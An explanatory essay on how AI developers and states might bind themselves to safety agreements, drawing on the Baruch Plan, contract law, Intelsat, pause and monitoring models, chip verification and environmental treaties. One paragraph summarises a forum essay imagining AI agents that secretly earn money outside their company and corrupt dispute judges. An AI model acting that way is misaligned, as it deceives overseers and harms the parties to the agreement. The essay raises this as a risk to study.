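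Critics, including Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought the veto hardly mattered. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious penalty would be war, and the other countries could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch had stressed the veto's importance in public so often that he could hardly compromise on it.

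The critics were right about war, but the Authority would also have made routine decisions about licences, inspections and the location of plants. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a Soviet adviser, expected any control organisation to be American in practice. The veto was the main hold the UN gave the Soviet Union over its rivals. Baruch wanted to remove it in cases of violations, while Moscow wanted it to cover atomic control as a whole.

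### The Soviet counterproposal

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. According to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, each government would have six months to pass its own laws against violations. The Security Council would oversee compliance, and its permanent members would keep their veto.

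Under this plan the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) objected that prohibition alone was unlikely to work, and that there would be no inspections or sanctions unless the Security Council approved them. The Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946) reported that Gromyko replied to demands for these safeguards by saying no country had the right to refuse a ban until others accepted its own plan. Each side proposed that the other give up its protection first.

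The Soviet position later moved a little. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes cables from Stalin's papers. In October, Foreign Minister Molotov denounced the American plan as a way to preserve a monopoly. In November, after the Americans criticised his proposals for leaving out international control, Molotov suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed.

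At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and it never took effect.

### Why it failed

Wallace's criticism suggests that fairer terms might have succeeded, but Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons either. Holloway doubts that Stalin and Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They still had good reason to offer a plausible alternative, because it made the American monopoly harder to exploit politically.

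The American offer was not entirely sincere either. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up hope of an agreement by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. American forces were demobilising while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, emphasises that Washington would not surrender its deterrent without adequate controls. Many officials also saw little need to trade away the atomic monopoly because they expected it to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

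Another possible reason for the failure, whatever either side's motives, is that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union, a closed and militarily vulnerable country, to its main rival. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied both sides. They conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and that better policymaking would probably not have prevented it.

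They are probably right, but the evidence about Stalin is weaker than it looks. A laggard that wanted an agreement but distrusted the leader would also have started a crash programme. Stalin was never offered a hold over the United States at the first stage, so no one can know how he would have responded. The Baruch Plan is therefore better evidence about what happens when a leader promises to bind itself last than about whether self-binding works.

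### Legal tools for a promise that must outlast a change in power

Companies, unlike the governments of 1946, can ask a court to enforce an agreement, but a contract signed before transformative AI arrives may make little sense afterwards. A leader might promise its rival a tenth of its profits from selling software, then earn its fortune in a way nobody foresaw.

O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019), suggests agreeing now on how to make some of the decisions later. The parties set the standard in advance, and someone applies it once the facts are known. The lead author of the Windfall Clause proposal, O'Keefe describes five legal tools:

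- **Options.** The leader makes an offer that it cannot withdraw for a fixed time, such as a licence at a set price. The laggard decides later whether to accept.
- **Impossibility doctrines.** A court releases a party when an event destroys a basic assumption of the contract. A mere change in the market is usually not enough.
- **Contractual standards.** The parties promise a kind of conduct, such as due professional skill, instead of listing every action.
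- **Renegotiation.** Specified events oblige the parties to bargain again in good faith.
- **Third-party resolution.** An expert, a standing dispute board or an arbitrator makes a binding decision.

A leader's promise to make its best efforts to share the benefits of AI would be nearly worthless without criteria for judging those efforts. An American court refused to enforce a publisher's and an author's promise to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because the contract gave no such criteria. Another court accepted a promise of due professional skill because the publishing industry had standards that gave it a meaning.

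The leader might use the legal doctrine of impossibility to escape its obligations, claiming that transformative AI had overturned the contract's assumptions. The contract should therefore say that the parties expected large changes and still intend to be bound. Treaty law has a similar doctrine for fundamental changes of circumstance, but O'Keefe cites a scholar who found no court case in which a state had invoked it successfully.

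Renegotiation is riskier for the laggard. O'Keefe warns that a party whose alternatives have improved can demand much better terms, and suggests making the advantaged party pay heavily if the talks fail. Suppose the two sides have 100 to divide, neither gets anything without a deal, and they agree on 50 each. Later, the leader becomes able to get 80 on its own. If they renegotiate and split the remaining 20 equally, the leader gets 90 and the laggard 10. But if the leader must pay the laggard 40 when talks fail, each side would have 40 without a deal, and splitting the remaining 20 equally gives them 50 each again.

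A technical expert can quickly decide whether a developer has crossed a capability threshold, but enforcing the decision usually requires going to court or arbitration. A dispute board set up at the start of a project already knows the facts when a dispute arises, and its rulings can bind the parties while they appeal. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce, including abroad, because an international convention supports them.

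None of this helps if the leader can deceive or overpower whoever enforces the contract. *Law-Following AI 3*, a forum essay, considers AI agents that work for a company and disregard the law. Such an agent might secretly earn money outside the company and pass it to the shareholders, so that the company never owed its rival a share. It might also corrupt the people judging the dispute. Law-abiding agents would refuse to do either, and the essay argues that this would make rivals much more willing to sign, though the agreement could still fail. The laggard would also have to confirm that the leader, which builds the agents, had made them obey the law.

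### Joint AI projects

The leader and its rivals could hold advanced AI through a joint project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes an international organisation that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, while its members enforced a moratorium on everyone else. This is the closest AI equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority. The leader would have to give up all its independent work at the frontier, which raises the same question of who stops first.

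Hadshar and MacAskill describe a less demanding precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was an international organisation that built a global satellite communications network under American leadership. Under its interim agreement of 1964, the American member started with 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from members with another 12.5%. The other members held 39%, and any group of them with more than 26.5% could block such a decision. The American member could also block anything the others wanted.

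A leader is more likely to accept these terms than equal voting, since nobody could outvote it. In an AI project, laggards with a blocking share could stop the leader from training or deploying a dangerous system through the project. They could not force it to share the results, because sharing would need the leader's votes. If the laggards mainly fear abandonment, the founding agreement has to guarantee their access, so that ending it requires a vote, which they could block.

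Voting rights also matter less than physical control of the computers. If all the computers are in the leader's country, its government can seize them after losing a vote. The project could spread them across several members, as Oppenheimer's group wanted to do with atomic plants, and encrypt its models so that running them required keys from more than one country. The leader's engineers would still know how to build another system, but these measures would delay a breakaway and make it more visible, giving the other members time to respond. Intelsat is a poor guide to how well the measures would work, because no member could have used a communications satellite to dominate the rest.

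### Is a leader strong enough to need binding strong enough to escape?

The objection to all these devices is that they could fail when they matter most, because a leader strong enough to need no one else can forfeit its pledge, ignore the vote and seize the computers. Zaidi and Dafoe mention a reason to take this objection more seriously for AI than for nuclear weapons. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, further weapons add little to its security. AI has no obvious point at which a larger advantage stops being useful, so a hold that is adequate today could become trivial.

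A lead in technology does not immediately remove every constraint. The United States could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union during its four-year nuclear monopoly. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, too little intelligence to choose good targets, and allies in Europe whom Soviet troops might have overrun. An AI leader could similarly be far ahead in software but depend on foreign chips, electricity and customers, which would give its rivals a hold over it for as long as that dependence lasted.

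The leader can also bind itself early, before it has much power to give up. In 1944, when the United States had no finished weapon to surrender, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating international control. But Bohr had no detailed plan for stages, verification or the disposal of weapons, and his visit mainly made Roosevelt suspect that he was a security risk. Serious planning did not begin until Hiroshima made the bomb public, when the United States already had a working weapon to give up.

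AI developers in 2026 have a better opportunity in some ways. Their rivals already know about the technology, and even the leader may soon need the protection it gives laggards. Early agreements are necessarily vague, but O'Keefe's tools help with this because they let the parties settle who will decide, and by what standard, before they know which issues will arise.

A hold over the leader can be useful even if it might fail. Suppose a promise would be worth 50 to the laggard if kept, but the laggard sees a 30% chance that the leader will become strong enough to ignore it. The promise is then worth 35, and the leader may be able to make up the other 15 in advance. A laggard that fears for its survival could still find a 30% chance intolerable. It would want the leader to stop before developing the capability that would let it ignore the promise, and would need a way to check that the leader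 had stopped.

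## Monitoring, delay and how long an agreement can last

Suppose two developers agree to work at half speed, but one secretly keeps working at full speed. If its rival finds out after six months and immediately returns to full speed, the cheater is ahead by three months of full-speed work. The lead then stops growing, but it doesn't shrink, because both developers are working at the same pace.

The time between a breach and its discovery is the *detection lag*. Stafford and Trager found that some deals survive without any monitoring, but a long lag usually makes restraint harder to sustain.

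### How long a lag is too long

Fudenberg and Koh add a lag to their model of two competing firms. Each new AI system now stays inside the firm for a fixed time. Only when the firm deploys it does the system earn money, create danger and become visible to the rival. The firms start level with each other, at the limit of what is safe, and *pacing* means advancing exactly as fast as safety research does. The model uses these symbols:

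- *g* is the speed of safety research, as a share of the fastest speed at which a firm can develop AI.
- α is the rate at which a firm's own full-speed development raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's development lowers them.
- *r* is the rate at which the firms discount future profits.
- λ is the rate of disaster while capability is above the safe limit. If the danger grows with the distance above that limit, λ stands for the constant rate that would make a race equally unattractive.
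- *L* is the lag.

If both firms pace for ever, each gets

*P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

A cheater races while its rival paces, and once the lag has passed they both race. When the danger is constant, cheating is worth

*B*(*L*) = 1/*a* − (1/*a* − 1/*b*) × exp(−*aL*),

where *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ. With no lag, this equals 1/*b*, the value of an open race. As the lag grows, it rises towards 1/*a*, the value of cheating that the rival never discovers.

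Proposition 4 of the paper describes what the firms can sustain:

- **Joint racing** is an equilibrium at every level of danger. If the rival is racing anyway, a firm that slows down loses profits without making anyone safer.
- **Joint pacing at low danger**, when λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), is impossible however short the lag.
- **Joint pacing at moderate danger**, when λ is between that level and (1 − *g*)α, is possible only if the lag is no longer than a critical length *L*\*, at which cheating and pacing are worth the same.
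- **Joint pacing at high danger**, when λ is at least (1 − *g*)α, is possible whatever the lag, because racing ahead alone is too risky to be worth it.

The first result seems to contradict the earlier finding that firms will not race when the danger is high. The results differ because the earlier finding used a stricter test, not because of the lag. Under that test, the firms' plans must also make sense from positions they never reach.

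In the earlier example, full-speed development by both firms raised their profits by 10% a year, and safety research advanced half as fast as capabilities could. Suppose that α is 20%, β is 10%, *r* is 15% and the disaster rate is 6% a year. Pacing is then worth 10 years of initial profit, and an open race is worth 9.1. Cheating is worth 9.5 with a one-year lag and 10.3 with a three-year lag, so the firms can sustain pacing with the shorter lag but not the longer one. The critical lag is 2.1 years.

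| Yearly disaster rate above the safe limit | Longest lag at which both firms will pace |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 1.0 years |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

With a three-year lag, the cheater ends up ahead by a year and a half of full-speed work. Its profits are about 16% higher than in an even race, as long as no disaster happens. The rival will still respond by racing. At a disaster rate of 6%, giving up a year's progress would cost the rival about a fifth of its profits and lower its total risk of disaster by at most about 12 percentage points.

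These lags look long because profits in the example change slowly. If every rate were ten times as high, the critical lag would shrink from 2.1 years to about two and a half months. The model also assumes a system is useless until the firm deploys it. A firm that used its internal systems to speed up its research could build a larger lead during the same lag, so the rival would have to discover the breach sooner.

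A firm can therefore gain by committing to reveal its internal progress. With the three-year lag, neither firm can trust the other to pace, so both race and each gets 9.1. If both revealed their progress as it happened, a cheater would set off a race at once and get only 9.1, so both could pace and each get 10. Each firm would give up the chance to cheat, but that chance was worthless because its rival was not going to pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an independent evaluator working inside the firm could make the commitment credible.

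However, if only one firm opens itself to inspection, its rival can still cheat in secret and has as much reason to do so as before. The firm should therefore commit to inspection on the condition that its rival does the same.

### Why time weakens a pause

The firms that Fudenberg and Koh study can pace forever if the lag is short enough. Gan studies a two-country pause that becomes harder to protect over time, even if both countries comply.

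The follower, which starts six months behind, advances through its own research and through the diffusion described earlier. Diffusion slows down as the gap narrows, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own slower research. A leader that halts therefore stays ahead for longer than six months. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up after

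*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. With *u* at 3.9 and δ at 13%, catching up takes 12 months. Gan's full model, in which the follower's research accelerates, gives the same 12 months with δ at 10.6%.

Gan derived diffusion's 81% share of the follower's early progress from the lag and the catch-up time, which are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simpler version with constant research speed, the share is 80%. If the catch-up time stayed at 12 months, that share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

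During a joint pause, both countries stop advancing their AI but continue safety research. Their stocks of computing power keep growing, doubling every six months in the example, so the later a follower breaks the agreement, the faster it can catch up. This is Powell's commitment problem again, but the shift in power is harder to see because the measured gap between the countries stays the same.

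Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring to prevent cheating. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, and a race is worth 1. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If its rival discovers the breach in time to respond, both countries race and the cheater gets 1. Cheating no longer beats pausing once the chance of discovery reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

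The less time the leader has to discover a breach before the follower catches up, the more intensive the monitoring must be to give a 32% chance of discovery. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months, so monitoring that would uncover a breach after 31 months on average is enough. This monitoring takes 0.86 from the 1.5 that each country gains from the pause. Neither country will give up more than its whole gain, and monitoring that uses all of it gives a 32% chance of discovery only if the leader has at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause.

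| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time if it cheats (months) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Do both still prefer it to a race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

A treaty that allowed ten months to detect a breach would therefore be adequate at the start but not a year later, when the follower could catch up in 8.6 months.

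The figure of 18.9 months depends heavily on some inputs and hardly at all on others:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
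| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and gains nothing from diffusion | Never |
| Developing AI at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The division of the benefits also affects how long cooperation lasts. In the original example, each country expects half the control over AI after a race. If the leader expects 55%, the follower has less to gain from the pause and more reason to cheat, and cooperation ends after 10.8 months. If the leader expects 45%, cooperation lasts 25.7 months.

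A modest side payment has a similar effect. If the leader gives the follower 0.1 of its 2.5 for as long as the follower complies, the pause could last about 22 months by Gan's formulas. But if the leader gave up 0.3, it would gain so little from the pause that it would be the one tempted to cheat, and the two could not sustain a pause at all.

Gan says the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. No evidence supports the payoffs, and some of the other assumptions are generous. Just enough monitoring to remove the incentive to cheat would still miss 68% of breaches. A government that wanted a 90% chance of discovering a breach in time would need six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, this would lower its payoff by 5.2, more than three times what each country gains.

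Gan also assumes that a follower that overtakes the paused leader has won something decisive, which may make the agreement look more fragile than it is. The follower's own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's at the same capability and date. Even if the follower cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader did nothing until the pause ended, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. How soon the follower could overtake the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself. The leader can cheat as well, and Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that response time also shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation may end after 12.4 months.

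The payoffs are also based on milder dangers than those in Gan's own simulations of AI development, in which racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than race, so the follower would have no reason to fear being caught. After 6.1 months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the leader to threaten it credibly, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. Very high danger therefore makes a pause more valuable but can make the leader's threat to race harder to believe.

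Gan compares the model with Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. In the example, cooperation would fail long before the five years had passed. Growth in computing power shortens the follower's catch-up time, so in this model a treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would stop that time from shrinking. The freeze would be expensive because the same chips serve paying customers. Better security at the leader's laboratories would also help, and would cost less. Halving diffusion would add 2.9 months to the follower's initial catch-up time.

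### What inspectors learn besides compliance

The only drawback of monitoring in Gan's model is the resources it uses. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections have a more serious drawback, because an inspector who can tell whether a state is cheating may also learn how to defeat that state.

Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter the first state from cheating, but must not reveal so much that the second would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If the first state will cheat unless inspectors have a 60% chance of noticing, but inspections good enough for even a 50% chance would show the second state how to win, no level of inspection works for both. They show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both states can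 arm.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspections, if one state cheated, the other would learn of it immediately and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. It would lose nothing by signing, and both would save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is so rare.

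Their first case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. The obstruction left other governments unsure that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. American suspicion had some basis, because Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

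Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count through ordinary spying.

The trade-off is worst when the forbidden activity is small, looks like something legal and takes place near other secrets. A large data centre, like a warship, is difficult to hide. The work inside it is much harder to check from a distance, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden system. Inspectors may need the code and training records to tell the difference, and these are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

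Inspection threatens the leader and the laggard differently. If inspectors pass on the leader's methods, which are its main secrets, the laggard catches up faster and has less reason to stay in the agreement. In Gan's model, a 10% change in the diffusion rate changes the catch-up time by about 0.6 months, so even a modest leak leaves the leader less time to respond to a breach.

A laggard has fewer methods worth stealing, but inspections may expose its weakness. A hostile state could use the locations of the laggard's data centres to plan sabotage or an attack. A leader that only wanted to save money could use the findings to lower its offer. Suppose the leader has been paying 16 because it believes racing is worth 15 to the laggard. If inspectors report that the laggard has too few chips for a race to be worth more than 5, the leader can cut the payment to 6.

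The leader will find it easier to let inspectors count its chips than read its code, while a weak laggard may prefer to have its code read. Identical inspections may look fair but burden one of them much more than the other.

### Chips that verify their own use

Developers could reveal less if an AI chip could confirm the one fact that an inspector needs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposal to give each chip a tamper-resistant processor that could prove how the owner had used the chip, or block certain uses. A developer might prove that it had kept a training run below an agreed size without showing anyone its code, and it would always know what information it was disclosing.

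States could use these devices in two kinds of agreement. Under a *verification-based* agreement, the chips prove compliance but do not enforce it. Under a *ruleset-based* agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and changing the rules requires cryptographic signatures from all or most of the participating states.

Aarne and Petrie think that a verification-based agreement would probably give the first state to cheat a smaller advantage than automatic enforcement would. When the other side discovers the breach, it can immediately use its own chips however it likes. Under an automatically enforced ruleset, a state that secretly found a way around the restrictions could build up a lead while its rival's chips were still locked. It could also refuse to sign any update that would unlock them.

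The disadvantage of verification is that an agreement can collapse overnight, leaving both sides with large stocks of unrestricted chips and a strong reason to race. A ruleset would be better if a state could win decisively, or cause a catastrophe, within hours of breaking the rules, but Aarne and Petrie do not currently find this plausible.

They use a simple model to show why the first cheater's advantage matters so much. The agreement is worth 1 to each of two states, and both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. A state keeps the agreement if

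*V* × (1 − *q*) × *p* < 1,

where *V* is the value of winning, *q* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the first state to cheat wins. With *V* at 1.5 and *q* at 10%, the agreement holds as long as cheating first gives less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%.

These limits are probably too optimistic, as Aarne and Petrie partly acknowledge, because most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit falls from 74% to 68%.

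The same model shows why a strong leader might refuse to sign. Suppose its chance of winning a race is 80%. Racing is then worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to the laggard, while the agreement is worth 1 to each, so only the laggard wants the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions. If it gave the leader 0.1, the leader would have 1.1 and the laggard 0.9, and both would be better off than in a race. The laggard has to make the concession here, unlike in most of the bargains described so far, because the agreement would treat the two as equals and the leader would lose the benefit of being ahead.

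Rivals will use the devices only if they trust them. A state might suspect that the manufacturer had built in a secret way around the protections. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each chip with two security processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, testing one in every thousand would give inspectors a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. That may be enough to discourage a state from building a large secret data centre out of such chips, but a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model.

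States would also have to keep track of powerful chips made without the device. A government could move some of its chips to a secret site and claim they had gone missing. Any state able to make its own AI chips could gradually leave a ruleset-based agreement by producing unrestricted ones, and a chip-making state that never joined would not be bound by it.

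## Agreements with many rivals and holdouts

Most of the bargains so far involve one leader and one laggard. In practice, a leader has several rivals, and each would like the others to accept the rules without having to accept them itself. A *holdout* is a developer that stays outside an agreement and benefits from its members' restraint.

Economists have studied holdouts mainly through environmental treaties, because every country gains from a cleaner atmosphere whether or not it helped. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled treaties that no third party can enforce and found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. In this research, a coalition is *stable* if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

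### Why stable coalitions are often small

In an invented example with ten equal developers, a developer that holds back loses 2.5, and its restraint gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. No developer will hold back alone, because it would lose 2.5 to gain 1. If all ten held back, each would have a net gain of 7.5.

Suppose three of ten developers sign an agreement. Each member gets 0.5, and each of the seven outsiders gets 3. If one member left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop. The one that left would then get nothing, so no member leaves. An outsider that joined would get 1.5 instead of 3, so no outsider joins either. The coalition is therefore stable at three members, and the outsiders collect 21 of the 22.5 it produces.

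*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a general rule for cases like this one. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of restraint divided by the benefit each act of restraint gives to a member. The table applies the rule to other costs.

| Cost of restraint | Stable number of members | Total gain if all ten joined | Total gain from the stable coalition |
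|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 75 | 22.5 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 45 | 27 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten developers join only when the agreement is worth very little to them. When each developer would give up little by showing restraint and all would benefit greatly if everyone did, a few members are enough to make the agreement worth keeping, so the rest can stay out without causing it to collapse. Barrett concludes that countries can sustain full cooperation on a global problem only if they have little to gain from cooperating.

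Repeated dealings do less to sustain an agreement when it has many members. In Barrett's repeated version, a member that breaks the agreement must make amends by holding back for a period while the others do not. In an agreement among three, each of the other two gets 1 by punishing the offender and would get 0.5 by forgiving it, so they punish. In an agreement among all ten, each of the other nine would get 1 by punishing and 7.5 by forgiving. They would rather forgive, and a developer that expects forgiveness has no reason to comply.

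The ten could write a treaty that lapses if anyone leaves. Each would then get 7.5 inside the treaty and nothing outside it, so all would sign. But if one left anyway, the other nine could still get 6.5 each by carrying on without it, so they would probably rewrite the treaty to allow that. A clause that brings the agreement into force only once enough developers have signed is still useful, because nobody has to hold back before the others do. Barrett thinks such clauses mostly serve to coordinate countries, since most treaties end up with more members than the minimum they require.

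The order in which developers decide also matters. If the ten developers decide publicly, one after another, the first seven refuse and leave the last three to form the coalition. A developer that can convincingly refuse early therefore does better than one known to care about safety.

Barrett models countries as identical and free to refuse any treaty. These assumptions fit states better than companies, because a government can force every company on its territory to follow a safety rule, though it cannot compel a foreign developer to join.

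### Paying others to join

The three members in the example could pay a fourth developer to join. The fourth would need a payment of 1.5 to match the 3 it would get outside. If the three split this equally, each ends up with 1, twice what it had before. But each payer could now get 3 by leaving, because the remaining three would have enough reason to continue. The larger coalition therefore holds only if the payers have committed to staying.

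*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) established this result for environmental treaties. Members can enlarge a coalition using only the gains from the enlargement, but this requires some form of commitment. With enough commitment, they may be able to bring in everyone. In the example, three committed developers could pay all seven outsiders 1.5 each. Each payer would end up with 4 and each recruit with 9, so everyone would be better off, but the holdouts would get the most.

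*Modesty pays* (Finus, 2004) objects that this result follows almost trivially from assuming commitment, and that a treaty that depends on committed members is not self-enforcing. Carraro and Siniscalco had already acknowledged the second point. Their later review, *International Environmental Agreements* (1997), calls such a treaty partially self-enforcing and adds that the payers need less commitment when countries differ.

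A variation on the example shows why differences between developers help. Suppose the leader values each developer's restraint at 3 instead of 1, perhaps because it has the most to lose from a disaster. It will hold back even if nobody else does, since it gives up 2.5 and gains 3. It will also be willing to pay a rival 1.5 to join, and it has no reason to stop paying as long as the rival would leave without the money. If there are two such leaders, however, each would prefer the other to pay.

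### The Montreal Protocol

Almost every country has joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to Osmani and Tol, the standard theory of coalitions cannot explain such high membership.

According to Barrett, the rich countries were unusual in that each would have wanted a ban even if no other country had agreed, because a ban was worth far more to them than it cost. Like the leader that values restraint at 3, they did not need to bind themselves before paying others. They still had to make the ban attractive to poorer countries and stop production from moving to places outside the treaty.

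The Montreal Protocol has a Multilateral Fund that pays for projects in developing countries, and its members restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free-riders. He contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no such deterrent.

Unlike payments, trade restrictions have more force when more countries apply them. Suppose that in the example of the ten equal developers, each member's refusal to trade lowers every outsider's payoff by 0.3 and leaves the members' payoffs unchanged. With three members, an outsider gets 2.1 and would get 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. With six members, an outsider gets 4.2 and would get 4.5 by joining, so it joins, and the remaining outsiders follow. Coalitions of three and of ten are both stable, and which one forms depends on the developers' expectations.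 *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) similarly concludes that linking trade to a shared benefit produces at best a coordination problem.

India's accession fits this account. India was planning to expand its production and use of the chemicals, and at first it resisted joining. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India signed in 1992, after its potential export market shrank and it was promised payments to help it phase the chemicals out. The Paris Agreement on climate change offered no comparable rewards or penalties, and in 2015, shortly before signing it, India announced plans to double its coal production.

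India faced the trade restrictions and received the offer of money at about the same time, so its decision cannot show how much each contributed. The payments were not large by the standards of other global problems, and *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* describes the Multilateral Fund's flows of money as relatively small. Finus reports a large backlog of unpaid contributions under the treaty. Rich countries that were willing to ban the chemicals still had an incentive to let others pay.

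AI developers are in a less favourable position than the rich countries were with the Montreal Protocol. A leading developer might adopt some safety rules whatever its rivals did, such as protecting its models from theft, because it would gain more than it lost. It would lose much more by slowing its research, possibly including its lead. Montreal is therefore not evidence that a pause could attract as many members as an agreement on security or testing.

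Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that severe trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases. AI developers could similarly invite everyone to agree to the rules that are easy to follow, while the few whose restraint matters most negotiate the more demanding ones.

### Voluntary commitments with penalties

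A government could avoid the problem of membership by punishing every developer that takes risks, whether or not it has promised to be careful. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares this blanket approach with punishing only developers that break a promise.

The model pairs developers from a population of 100 in races for a large prize. A careful developer pays for its precautions, while one that cuts corners pays nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast. A developer that cuts corners and wins may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. Developers tend to copy the strategies of those that do better, and occasionally try another at random.

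The outcome without any rules depends on the risk of disaster. At a speed of 1.5, there are three ranges:

- **Below 33%**, cutting corners gives developers the most in total, and they learn to do it.
- **Between 33% and 78%**, they would do better if everyone were careful, but they learn to cut corners.
- **Above 78%**, they learn to be careful without any intervention.

This example assumes a risk of 50% and ignores the small profits that developers earn along the way. Two careful developers each earn 50 per round on average, because they share a prize worth 100 per round. If one of them cuts corners, it finishes first and earns 75, while the careful one gets nothing. If both cut corners, each earns 37.5, so the game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma.

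Han and colleagues then let developers offer to commit to safety before each race. A commitment takes effect only if both sides agree, and each round it costs those who commit a fee, which stands for the options they give up. The developers can follow five strategies:

| Strategy | Offers to commit? | Conduct in the race | Punishes a rival that breaks its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Careful if the rival also commits, otherwise cuts corners | Yes |
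| Passive member | Yes | Careful if the rival also commits, otherwise cuts corners | No |
| Cheat | Yes | Always cuts corners | No |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always cuts corners | No |
| Independent | No | Always careful | No |

Punishment slows both the offender and the developer that inflicts it. In another version, an outside institution punishes offenders in place of the enforcers, with similar results.

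Under voluntary commitments, nobody punishes a developer that never promised to be careful. When risk is low, developers that openly take risks therefore become the most common, which is the desirable outcome in this model. If a penalty on all risk-takers, whether or not they made a promise, were effective and easy to impose, it would make many developers careful even when taking more risk would benefit them.

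In the lower part of the middle range, enforcers become the most common type of developer. They are never careful with a developer that refuses to commit, so refusing brings no gain. Voluntary commitments improve safety most where punishment harms the punisher a lot relative to the offender. A blanket system often fails there, because a developer that is careful with everyone must keep harming itself to punish those that are not. If punishment is too weak, some cheats survive under voluntary commitments as well.

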